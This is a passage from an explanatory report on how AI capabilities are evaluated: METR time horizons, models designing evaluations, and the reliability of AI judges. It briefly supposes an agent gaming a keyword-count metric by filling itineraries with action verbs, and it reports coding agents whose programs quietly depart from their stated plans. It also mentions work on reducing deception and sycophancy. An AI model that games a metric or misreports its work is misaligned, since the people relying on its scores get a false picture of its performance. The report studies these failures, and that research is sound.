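| Researcher's estimate | 3.8 | None |
| One successful attempt | 2.7 | $2,000 |
| Four successful attempts | 1.6 | $8,000 |
| Sixteen successful attempts | 1.3 | $32,000 |

Ten such tasks with four successful attempts each would take 1,600 hours of skilled work and cost $80,000. The real cost would be higher, because METR also has to recruit people, some of whom will fail. An organisation that wants dozens of week-long tasks will therefore be tempted to rely on estimates, even though these are the least accurate source.

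Estimates can also be consistently too low. A finance professional estimated that the tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, would take an average of 12.5 hours each. Analysts who then did the tasks averaged more than 18 hours, with a range of 6.5 to 35. The professional had assumed efficient work in a familiar routine, but the analysts had to follow somebody else's marking scheme and sometimes prepare presentations.

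METR suspects that its own measured times err the other way and are too long. Its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the same work every day, so they probably take longer. METR suggests treating a 2-hour task as 2 hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. A model with an 8-hour horizon may therefore be able to replace much less than an experienced employee's day of work.

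### Why the old tasks failed above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, evaluators need tasks that are clearly too long for it. None of the 228 tasks was longer than 30 hours. For a model with a 1-hour horizon, a 30-hour task is almost five doublings above the horizon, and with a β of 0.6 the formula predicts a 5% success rate. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the same task is less than one doubling above the horizon, and the predicted success rate is 37%. The tasks are too short to show where the second model clearly begins to fail, so the upper part of its curve depends mostly on the formula and on its results on easier tasks.

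There were also very few long tasks. According to METR, most of the tasks used in the original calculation took contractors 8 hours or less. By early 2026, the collection had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and 4 reliably.

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for the long tasks were more often guessed than measured.

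Small choices in the analysis also had large effects near the limit:

- Without the public tasks, about 15% of the collection, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few RE-Bench problems, on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.
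- In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and recent horizons fell by up to 20%.

Most of these changes stay within the published confidence intervals, which are very wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula. The choice of tasks often shifts a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and more elaborate statistics cannot make up for a lack of long tasks.

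### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results, which include the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year. From 2019 through 2025, they doubled a little less than twice a year, or grew less than fourfold annually. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative. By November, the best models had reached roughly 40 hours, a full working week.

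The new tasks let METR measure above 16 hours, but their human times are harder to check. Faisal describes them as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. If METR's earlier finding about estimates also applies here, a task listed at 40 hours could plausibly take 10 to 160 hours. The errors partly cancel out over many tasks, unless the estimators tend to err in the same direction.

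The update also found that no model met METR's standard on open-ended work that requires judgment. METR had earlier found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A horizon of a week therefore applies to well-specified tasks whose results software can verify, and most jobs include a lot of other work.

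### Which results survive errors in the human times

If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend does not change. For example, if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, log₂ *t* in the formula rises by one for every task, so log₂ *h* rises by one for every model. All the horizons double, but their doubling time stays the same.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 found the same pattern in METR's data. Systematic errors in the human times shifted the horizons, but the doubling time held steady. Random errors had much less effect. METR treats each human time as exact, and when ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the times, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by only 14%.

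METR estimates how long a task takes humans by averaging only the times of successful attempts. If a person works for ten hours and gives up, those hours are not counted, so the task looks shorter than it is. Taking failed attempts into account raised the time horizons by between 28% and 47%.

METR's own attempt to correct for noise has the opposite effect, lowering the estimated horizons. When measurements are noisy, the longest recorded times are likely to be exaggerated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its error is positive. METR estimated the effect by adding increasing amounts of artificial noise to the human times, recording how the horizon changed, and extending that pattern back to zero noise. The result suggested that the true horizons of the best models were about 30% lower, although METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. For a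 published horizon of 12 hours, the first correction would give about 15 to 18 hours and the second about 8.

The trend is less reliable if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that cannot be tested with the public data. Because these people would work faster, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. Recent models would then have longer horizons, and progress would have been faster, than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

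Nguyen and Fithian's paper of October 2026 takes the human times as given and examines how well they predict what is difficult for an AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose.

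Their curve predicted results on unfamiliar task families better than METR's type of formula on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincided, so the flat region does not account for the recent gains.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore rank the models well even where the hours attached to them are misleading. But a good ranking is not enough for a company to know whether a model can do a particular three-day job.

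The 80% horizons are more doubtful. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argues that METR overstates them by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR's own alternative curves, however, mostly made the 80% horizons longer. Since two careful analyses of the same results disagree even about the direction of the error, it is unwise to use the 80% horizons to decide what to delegate. Moss adds that the correction changes forecasts of when AI will reach a given level by at most about a year, because it shifts all the models together. Moss also says that the uncertainty ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as known.

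### Using models in place of the contractors

AI already does some of the analysis around these tests. ErnestScribbler says that AI wrote practically all the code for the robustness check and helped come up with the ideas. Much of what METR's staff do during the main run, such as restarting crashed attempts, is the kind of technical work that current agents do well, and handing it over would save days. But a model that ran the entire procedure on itself would still need data on how long the tasks take people.

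*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to estimate those times without hiring anyone. It first estimates how difficult each task is for AI from the results of many models. Then it takes METR's tasks, which have human times, and fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time. It uses that line to convert the difficulty of any other task into an estimated human time. The method has been applied to four collections without exact times, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems.

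This would be far cheaper than paying contractors, and it may work well for tasks similar to METR's. But the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found is a problem, because if 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for models, the models' results contain almost no information about which ones take humans longer. Human time also predicts difficulty poorly in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a weak link on video-understanding tasks, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work.

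Using such times to calculate a model's horizon raises a further difficulty. A task would count as long because models fail at it, and a model would get a long horizon because it succeeds at tasks that other models fail. The horizon would then mostly be the models' ranking expressed in hours, with no new evidence about people. The method is also least certain for the longest tasks, where cheap estimates would help most. METR's old collection has no human times above 30 hours with which to calibrate the line, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line stays straight beyond that point. If no model has solved a task, the results show only that it is harder than the tasks models have solved, and it could take a person two days or two months.

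## Models asked to design evaluations

METR's time horizon estimates became unreliable above 16 hours because it had too few long tasks. Models would relieve that shortage if they could design good evaluations. They can already write much of the software an evaluation needs, but they are worse at deciding what it should measure. When METR had models design evaluations in 2026, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

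### METR's exercise

METR could use models' help in designing evaluations. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tried the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. To establish one by testing alone, METR would have had to develop more hard tasks.

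For the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the staff considered none of the designs useful. The summary also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

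These findings can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The bar for the rating may be lower than usefulness. For example, a design could be sensible enough to discuss with a colleague but need so much repair that starting again would be quicker. Or the rating may describe a model's work as a whole, while the staff judged the usefulness of each design. Either way, the models improved over the year, but METR's staff did not get an evaluation they considered useful.

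How bad this result is depends on how often human proposals are good enough to use, since experienced evaluators discard ideas too. If one human proposal in ten is usable, a batch of ten would contain no usable proposals about 35% of the time, so a model that produced such a batch might be no worse than a person. If half of human proposals are usable, only about one batch in a thousand would contain none.

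METR needed people to score the designs because no program can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Testing a design properly would mean running it on several models, checking whether it separates strong models from weak ones, reading the attempts for signs of cheating, and checking whether the scores predict anything about real work. That could take weeks per design. Asking experts is faster, but they can be wrong about which evaluations will be informative.

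The same difficulty may explain why models are behind in this area. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and gets a reward for the successful ones. Software can check a proof or a program immediately. The quality of an evaluation is ill-defined and slow to confirm, so it is much harder to reward a model for designing a good one.

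Progress in this work is also hard to track, because nobody can calculate a rate of improvement from ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above". METR can calculate one for time horizons, as the number of months they take to double. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR had noticed a related weakness in Mythos 5. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This is only one task, but choosing a measure of success is a large part of designing an evaluation, and Mythos 5 did it poorly even though it had just set new records on METR's software tasks.

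### What coding agents chose to measure

In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's AWS AI Labs gave a model the source code of a finished AI agent and asked it to write an evaluation of that agent. In most versions of the experiment, the model also received traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agent did, including its tool calls and recoveries from errors. Traces can reveal faulty reasoning behind a correct final answer.

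AgentEvalBench is a collection of 20 fairly small agents to evaluate. They do tasks such as searching for hotels, planning trips, extracting information from medical documents and managing network equipment. They average 957 lines of code and have between zero and nine tools. The researchers wrote two requests for each agent. One was little more than "evaluate this agent", and the other specified what to measure, such as whether the medical terms the agent extracted were correct. Each version of the experiment therefore produced 40 evaluations.

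The researchers supplied five test scenarios per agent and collected the traces in advance, so the models did not have to invent the tasks. They had to decide what to measure and write the scoring program, which was less than METR's exercise required.

Zhou and colleagues found three common faults in the evaluations that coding agents wrote without guidance, one of which they call metric proliferation. The coding agents produced a dozen or more scattered metrics per system and favoured operational figures such as response times and the number of tokens used. These are easy to compute from a trace but do not show whether the agent being evaluated did its job. A hotel-search agent that quickly found a hotel in the wrong city would still score well on response time.

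The code was also over-engineered. It was two to three times as long as necessary and spread over five to seven files. The extra length makes an evaluation slower to check, because a person has to read the code to check it.

The worst fault for validity was what the researchers call plan-code drift. The coding agent wrote a sensible plan and then a program that did something else, which a manager who read only the plan would not have known. A 1,031-line plan for evaluating a career-advice agent specified that subject experts would rate the answers from 1 to 5, but the program checked whether the answers contained certain keywords. The program for a trip-planning agent counted matches with a list of 30 action verbs, so the sentence "the museum was closed" scored the same as a detailed plan for a visit.

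In this experiment, having a model plan without guidance before it wrote code mostly made the evaluations worse. The plans averaged 584 lines, and the programs written from them were more than twice as long as those written directly. Eleven of the 20 evaluations produced from the vague request included a report generator that never ran. An AI judge compared evaluations written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without a planning stage, and preferred those without one in about 74% of cases, counting ties as half. For evaluations written by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was only 56%.

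### The written guidance and its effect

Zhou and colleagues then built EvalAgent, which is the same coding assistant, Claude Code, with a set of written guidance that they call evaluation skills. It has three kinds of material:

- step-by-step instructions, for example to study the agent and its traces first and to pick metrics that each capture a different aspect of its behaviour
- templates for the plan and the report, and ready-made code for reading traces
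- a service that looks up the current documentation of software libraries, because libraries change faster than companies train new models

The assistant opens only the parts it needs at each stage. Its instructions for writing the program are to get a minimal version working first and to follow the plan exactly, without adding to it.

The main measure of success, Eval@1, is the share of evaluations that run without errors and give meaningful results on the first attempt. An evaluation fails if all its scores are zero, if it uses invented data instead of the agent's real records, or if it treats the agent's own answers as correct, which would give every agent the same score. Checking only whether the code runs would not be enough, because evaluations written from unguided plans often caught their own errors, kept running and reported only zeros, which a careless reader could mistake for a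 finding about the agent.

The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The success rates cover all 40 evaluations, while the figures for metrics and code cover the 20 with a vague request.

| What the model had | Worked first time | Average metrics defined in the code | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with code and traces, no tools | 17.5% | 4.9 | 694 |
| Tools and the agent's code, no traces | 60% | 7.1 | 1,068 |
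| Tools, code and traces | 35% | 7.2 | 844 |
| The same, with a planning stage | 30% | 12.0 | 1,902 |
| The same, with planning and written guidance | 65% | 1.4 | 289 |

The improvement from 17.5% to 65% in the study's summary compares the full system with a model that had no tools and only one prompt. The fairest comparison is with the planning version, which had everything except the guidance. The success rate was 30% (12 of 40 evaluations) without the guidance and 65% (26 of 40) with it, which is still a large gain and unlikely to be luck.

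Only the planning version typically produced a dozen metrics. The other unguided versions averaged between five and seven. The guided system's figure of 1.4 probably understates how much it measured, since it could reuse a library's ready-made metric without defining a new one. Its plan for the career-advice agent had three metrics, and the program implemented exactly those three.

The version given only the agent's code did almost as well as the guided system, with 24 successes to 26. Zhou and colleagues explain that it didn't have to read traces, which is difficult, and that some of its evaluations tested stand-ins rather than the agent's real behaviour. By their own definition, such evaluations should have counted as failures, so the 60% is probably too high. This also suggests that Eval@1 does not catch every empty evaluation.

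It is less clear how much of the gain came from knowledge about evaluation. When the researchers removed the documentation service but kept the rest of the guidance, Sonnet's success rate fell from 65% to 20%, lower than with no guidance at all. The programs used outdated names for the models they were supposed to call. Much of the improvement in Eval@1 therefore came from up-to-date documentation, which would help with almost any programming job.

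The remaining failures were mostly technical too. Nine of Sonnet's 14 had the same cause, a missing function that the evaluation library expected by default. Changing one setting would have fixed them and raised the success rate to about 87.5%. Faults like these are easy to notice because the program crashes, whereas a program that measures the wrong thing, such as the number of verbs in a travel plan, can run without an error.

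The effect of guidance on what the evaluations measured is therefore more interesting than the success rate. Of the 20 evaluations written from unguided plans, 15 relied at least partly on counting keywords. With guidance, the number fell to 4, and 17 of the 20 used a language model to judge the meaning of the agent's output. Counting keywords is a crude measure. A language model can at least distinguish a plan from a statement that a museum is closed, though it also makes errors.

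### Who judged the evaluations

Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the judging. It compared the guided system's evaluations with those of each unguided version and preferred the guided ones in 84% to 100% of cases, with ties again counting as half. It worked as an agent, opening files and checking plans against code, and scored each pair on five criteria. The researchers gave the most weight to the relevance of the metrics (30%), followed by code quality (25%).

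Three human experts judged only the comparison with the planning version. Without knowing which system had written which evaluation, they favoured the guided system in 79.5% of their judgments and called 10.5% ties. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The model picked the same overall winner as the majority of experts in 39 of the 40 pairs. This is weaker evidence for the AI judge than it would be if the winners had been more evenly split. The model chose the guided system in 35 or 36 pairs, depending on which Claude model had written the evaluations, so the experts must have chosen it in at least 34. A judge that always chose the guided system without opening any files would have matched the experts in at least 85% of pairs.

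The model matched the experts on individual criteria 75% of the time. Agreement was 97.5% on the relevance of the metrics, but only 60% on whether the code followed the plan and 50% on the quality of the plan. Zhou and colleagues attribute the two low figures to subjectivity, but that is hard to reconcile with how rarely the experts disagreed with each other. A more worrying explanation is that the judge, a Claude model, has trouble detecting when code departs from the plan, a mistake other Claude models had just made.

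The judge may have preferred the guided system partly because its judging criteria match the guidance given to the assistant. Both call for focused metrics and concise code, and the same researchers wrote both. Favouritism towards the judge's own model family cannot explain the preference, since Claude models wrote the evaluations on both sides of the comparison.

Zhou and colleagues had no right answers for checking the evaluations' verdicts about the 20 agents, so they asked the experts and the model which of two evaluations was more useful. The study shows that written guidance makes evaluations look much more sensible to experts, which is a good sign but doesn't establish that the verdicts are correct. A stronger test would be to plant known faults in the agents and count how many each evaluation finds.

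### Working towards a given measure

AI agents have done far better when people chose the measure for them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic, looking for ways to make models behave as their developers intend. On measures that people had set, the agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

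An agent can use a fixed measure to check whether it is making progress. It can try a method, look at the score, keep what helped and try again until the budget runs out. Persistence and speed help a lot in this kind of work, and agents have plenty of both. An agent choosing a measure has no such signal, because a bad metric produces scores as easily as a good one.

The trip-planning example shows the risk of choosing the wrong measure. An agent told to raise that score could fill every itinerary with action verbs, which would raise the score without improving the holidays. A more capable agent would discover this sooner, so the value of its work depends on whoever chose the measure.

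METR's tests of new models before their release support the same conclusion. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The task has a numerical goal, and the model can see how close it is to reaching it. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", largely because of a strong result on this task, along with information from Anthropic. It still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though METR was uncertain. Anthropic could edit both of METR's summaries before METR approved the final text.

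Comparing these results with METR's design exercise is only suggestive, because the models, the work and the judges all differed. The two kinds of request in Zhou and colleagues' experiment allow a cleaner comparison, because only the instruction changed. When the request specified what to measure, the success rate rose from 7.5% to 25% for the single-prompt version and from 20% to 32.5% for the version with tools and traces. The other two unguided versions gained 5 percentage points or less. The guided system gained nothing, perhaps because its guidance already supplied what a specific request adds. These figures mostly reflect whether the program worked, so they are weak evidence of whether the models would have chosen the right measure on their own.

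For now, it probably makes sense for a person to say what matters, a model to write the scoring program, and the person to read that program before anyone trusts the scores. With the written guidance, the model took about four minutes per evaluation, and a programmer can read the resulting 289 lines, in two files, in about an hour. With the unguided plans, a reviewer would have to read 1,902 lines in eight or nine files, and a busy one would be tempted to read the plan instead.

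This arrangement only covers what people have thought of measuring. Anthropic's agents worked on failures that researchers had already described well enough to measure. An agent told to reduce sycophancy has no reason to look for failures that nobody has described yet, but evaluators who test a new model for dangerous abilities often have to find such failures.

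## AI judges scoring the work of AI agents

Keyword counts are too crude to score most open-ended work, and skilled human raters are expensive, so evaluators often use an AI judge, which is a model that scores a model's output or behavior. AI judges come close to human raters when they can compare the work with an expert's solution. Without such a solution, they have missed many mistakes in scientific code, and nearly all models have done no better than chance when choosing between research proposals.

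### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with a long prompt. The prompt describes the task, gives a rubric (a list of criteria that explains what each score means) and includes the work to be scored, which can be the agent's final output or a transcript of everything it did. The judge returns a score, often with a short justification, and software collects the scores. If the work is too long for one prompt, the judge can itself be an agent that opens files and runs code.

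Some judges score each piece of work separately, for example from 1 to 5. Others compare two pieces and pick the better one. Picking is easier, because the judge does not have to decide what a 4 means, but the result does not show whether either piece is good enough to use.

Features unrelated to quality can also influence the scores. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites earlier research that found judges were affected by the order, length and style of the answers they compared. Evaluators can largely cancel out the effect of order by asking twice, with the answers swapped, and averaging the results. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Some biases, including those towards style and authority, are also common among human raters.

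To check a judge, evaluators have people score a sample of the same work without seeing the judge's scores. At least two people should score each item, so that the judge can be compared with their agreement with each other. Published research often leaves out part of this check. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 of them reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. The simplest one is Cohen's kappa:

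κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each score. As with Fleiss' kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Scoring code that converts brain recordings

Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, tested AI judges on a tedious, error-prone scientific job. They took eight published datasets of mouse brain activity, most of them stored in different ways, and asked two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4), to convert them all to one format. Each agent made three attempts per dataset. A program then used the converted data to train a decoder, which predicts from brain activity what the mouse was doing. Zhang and Branson also wrote a reference solution for every dataset.

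Automatic checks were not enough to score the attempts. In one run, Claude Code divided the recordings into time steps so long that much of the detail was lost, yet the decoder performed better than with the reference solution. In all its attempts at another dataset, Codex gave a time in seconds where the reference used minutes. This counted against it, although the instructions did not specify a unit and the choice did not affect the later analysis.

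Two human evaluators therefore rated 1,236 individual decisions, such as which trials to leave out. They rated each one as incorrect, concerning, ok, matching the reference or better than the reference. The correlation between their ratings was 0.607.

Claude and Codex then acted as judges, using the same rubric. When they could read the original paper, its code and a description of the task, their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the human ratings. The correlation rose to about 0.50 when the judges also received the reference solution and a document explaining its choices.

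The table groups the five ratings into two classes: mistakes (incorrect or concerning) and sound decisions (the rest). It treats the first evaluator's ratings as the truth. The percentages and kappas are calculated from the counts Zhang and Branson published.

| Rater | Overall agreement | Mistakes missed | Sound decisions flagged as mistakes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human evaluator | 90% | 40% | 5% | 0.55 |
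| Claude, no reference | 84% | 72% | 8% | 0.22 |
| Codex, no reference | 75% | 44% | 22% | 0.24 |
| Claude with reference | 79% | 28% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Codex with reference | 71% | 14% | 31% | 0.30 |

Overall agreement is misleading here. The first evaluator found only 159 mistakes, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with it 87% of the time. Giving Claude the reference helped it find far more of those mistakes, but it also lowered Claude's overall agreement with the first evaluator.

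With the reference, both judges missed fewer mistakes than the second evaluator did but raised many more false alarms. About two-thirds of Claude's flags, and slightly more of Codex's, were on decisions that the first evaluator considered sound. Zhang and Branson describe the judges as "rigid and literal" because they often marked a solution as wrong when it differed only superficially from the reference.

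Such a judge could still save a reviewer a lot of reading. Codex flagged 469 decisions, including 137 of the 159 mistakes, so a reviewer who checked only those would do 38% of the work and could find 86% of the mistakes.

The reference solutions take the most work. For each one, a scientist has to study the paper, write the code and document every choice, which is why Zhang and Branson covered only eight datasets. Once a solution exists, a judge can use it to score any number of attempts. Zhang and Branson used their judges to compare newer models and different prompts. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with a revised prompt, averaged 91%, but it still did not produce a correct dataset every time.

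Even the human ratings would fail some proposed standards for agreement. Caban recommends a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory research and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy a system, but the two evaluators reached only 0.55. These thresholds are for Krippendorff's alpha, which is almost identical to kappa in this case. Better raters might not agree much more often, because several ways of converting a dataset can be defensible.

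### Why agreement between judges proves little

When both judges, Claude and Codex, had the reference, their ratings had a correlation of 0.726. They agreed with each other more closely than the two people did, and much more closely than either judge agreed with a person. Repeated runs of the same judge had a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8, so the two judges agreed with each other almost as closely as each agreed with itself. Someone who saw only the judges' scores could easily mistake this agreement for accuracy.

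A short calculation shows why that conclusion would be unsafe. Suppose that all raters' scores depend on the true quality of the work and that their errors are independent. The correlation between two raters' scores is then the product of their correlations with true quality.

- Two equally good people with a correlation of 0.607 would each have a correlation of √0.607, or about 0.78, with true quality.
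- A judge with a correlation of 0.50 with one of these people would have a correlation of 0.50 / 0.78, or about 0.64, with true quality.
- Two such judges would have a correlation of 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41, with each other.

The actual figure was 0.726, so the judges probably share something besides the ability to recognize quality. The calculation would give a different result if the two people shared errors that the judges did not make, and the correlations alone cannot rule this out. But Zhang and Branson noticed that the judges read the reference literally, which is a plausible source of shared errors.

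Claude and Codex also shared many false alarms. Of the 1,077 decisions that the first evaluator considered sound, Claude flagged 219 and Codex 332. They had 191 false alarms in common, but would have had only about 68 if their false alarms had been independent. Zhang and Branson tried counting a mistake only when both judges flagged it, but this removed just 28 of Claude's 219 false alarms and lost 7 of the real mistakes Claude had found. Some of the shared false alarms may be mistakes that the first evaluator overlooked.

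A common precaution is to have one company's model judge another's work. Zhang and Branson found no evidence that this helped. Claude and Codex come from different companies, but they had the same rubric and reference solution and seem to have used them in much the same way.

### Self-preference

Evaluators take this precaution mainly because of self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own work, or that of related models, higher than its quality warrants. Familiarity may be one cause. *Play Favorites* cites a 2024 study by Stureborg and colleagues, which found that judges tend to give higher scores to text with lower perplexity, meaning text that is easier for a model to predict. A model can usually predict its own style well, and probably that of closely related models, so it could favour both without recognising who wrote the text.

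A judge that gives its own work the highest score may simply have done the best work. To measure self-preference, researchers therefore need a separate measure of quality, usually ratings by people. A simple statistical method fits this formula to the judge's scores:

judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *c* × own

Here "own" is 1 for the judge's own work and 0 for everyone else's. The numbers *a* and *b* describe how the judge uses its scale, and *c* is the self-preference.

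Suppose people give the answers of two other models average scores of 5 and 6, and the judge gives them 5 and 6.5. One point on the human scale is then worth 1.5 points on the judge's, so answers that people rate at 7 should get 8 from the judge. If people rate the judge's own answers at 7 and the judge gives them 8.5, its self-preference is half a point. Simply subtracting the human score from the judge's would give 1.5 points, three times the correct figure. To measure whether the judge also favours models from its own family, researchers can add another term to the formula for those models' work.

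The method assumes that people notice everything that makes an answer good. If they overlook a way in which the judge's own answers are better, the formula counts the difference as favouritism. A judge from another model family can help to check this. If it also scores those answers higher than the human ratings predict, self-preference is probably not the reason. Kaddour and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that GPT and Gemini both gave higher forecasts to GPT's patches than to Gemini's. In their study and in Zhang and Branson's, self-preference seems to have mattered less than errors shared by models from different companies. Both studies involved code, though, and judges may favour a familiar style more when they score prose.

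### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal has no reference solution, because its value depends on experiments that nobody has run yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could at least predict which proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

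At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement was 68% on judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the text.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time, but this estimate often compares scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where the same additional researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

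The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the recorded preference in 60% of the pairs, and the worst in about 41%. With only 92 pairs, the best of 19 judges picking at random would have a roughly even chance of reaching 60%. Fable 5's result is probably not pure luck, however, because its score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest. Its score rose by as much when it rated the proposals one at a time.

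Fable 5 did much better on the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions, getting 69% right. This implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals addressed the same question, and models tended to prefer the one that answered it better, despite an instruction in the rubric not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

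Better prompts might therefore close part of the gap, but more capable models have not done so. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance on TASTE, although they were among the strongest models on general agentic tasks. Baig and colleagues caution that 92 pairs are too few to compare the models with much confidence.

People would probably score below 77% on ordinary proposals, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs with a clear favourite. On unselected pairs, one researcher's preference hardly predicts another's, so no judge could match individual researchers' preferences very often. A laboratory that used an AI judge to sort all its ideas would have many pairs without a clear favourite, so even a careful comparison of the judge's choices with its staff's might not show whether the judge was any good.

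*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) proposes citations as a different standard, one that needs no hired raters. Its researchers trained a judge on 700,000 pairs of scientific papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many citations and the other had few. Citations are plentiful and reflect the opinions of many scientists. But fashionable topics and well-known authors attract more of them, and they arrive years after someone had to decide whether to do the research.

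### Rating philosophical arguments

Models have done somewhat better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of 560 short texts that take a position on a topic such as decision theory, philosophy or the risks of AI, with 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the arguments using a detailed rubric, and models then rated the same arguments. METR included LMCA among its five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5.

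According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The highest realistic score is about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. Four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then discussed them for a total of seven to eight hours, to estimate that maximum.

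Cooper and colleagues report that the best models were still well below the ceiling in August 2026. Their index combines LMCA, which counts for 60%, with two other tests. Claude Opus 5 had the highest total, 73.6. Even with full marks on the other two tests, it would have needed about 56 on LMCA to reach that total, so its correlation with the experts was at least 0.56. If the judge's and the experts' ratings both follow bell curves, a judge with that correlation picks the better of two random arguments about 69% of the time, compared with 82% at the ceiling.

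Newsroom America reports that models still fell short of human performance in November, when METR had them score philosophical arguments for the update by Kinniment and colleagues. The gap may close soon, since LMCA scores have risen fairly steadily and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated in August that models would start to reach the ceiling about a year later.

Arguments may be easier to judge than proposals because most of the evidence is in the text. A careful reader can find a gap in an argument, but needs experience with similar experiments to know whether a proposed experiment will work. The LMCA ratings also depend heavily on Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a high score partly means that a model shares Cooper's opinions.

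### Where AI judges match people

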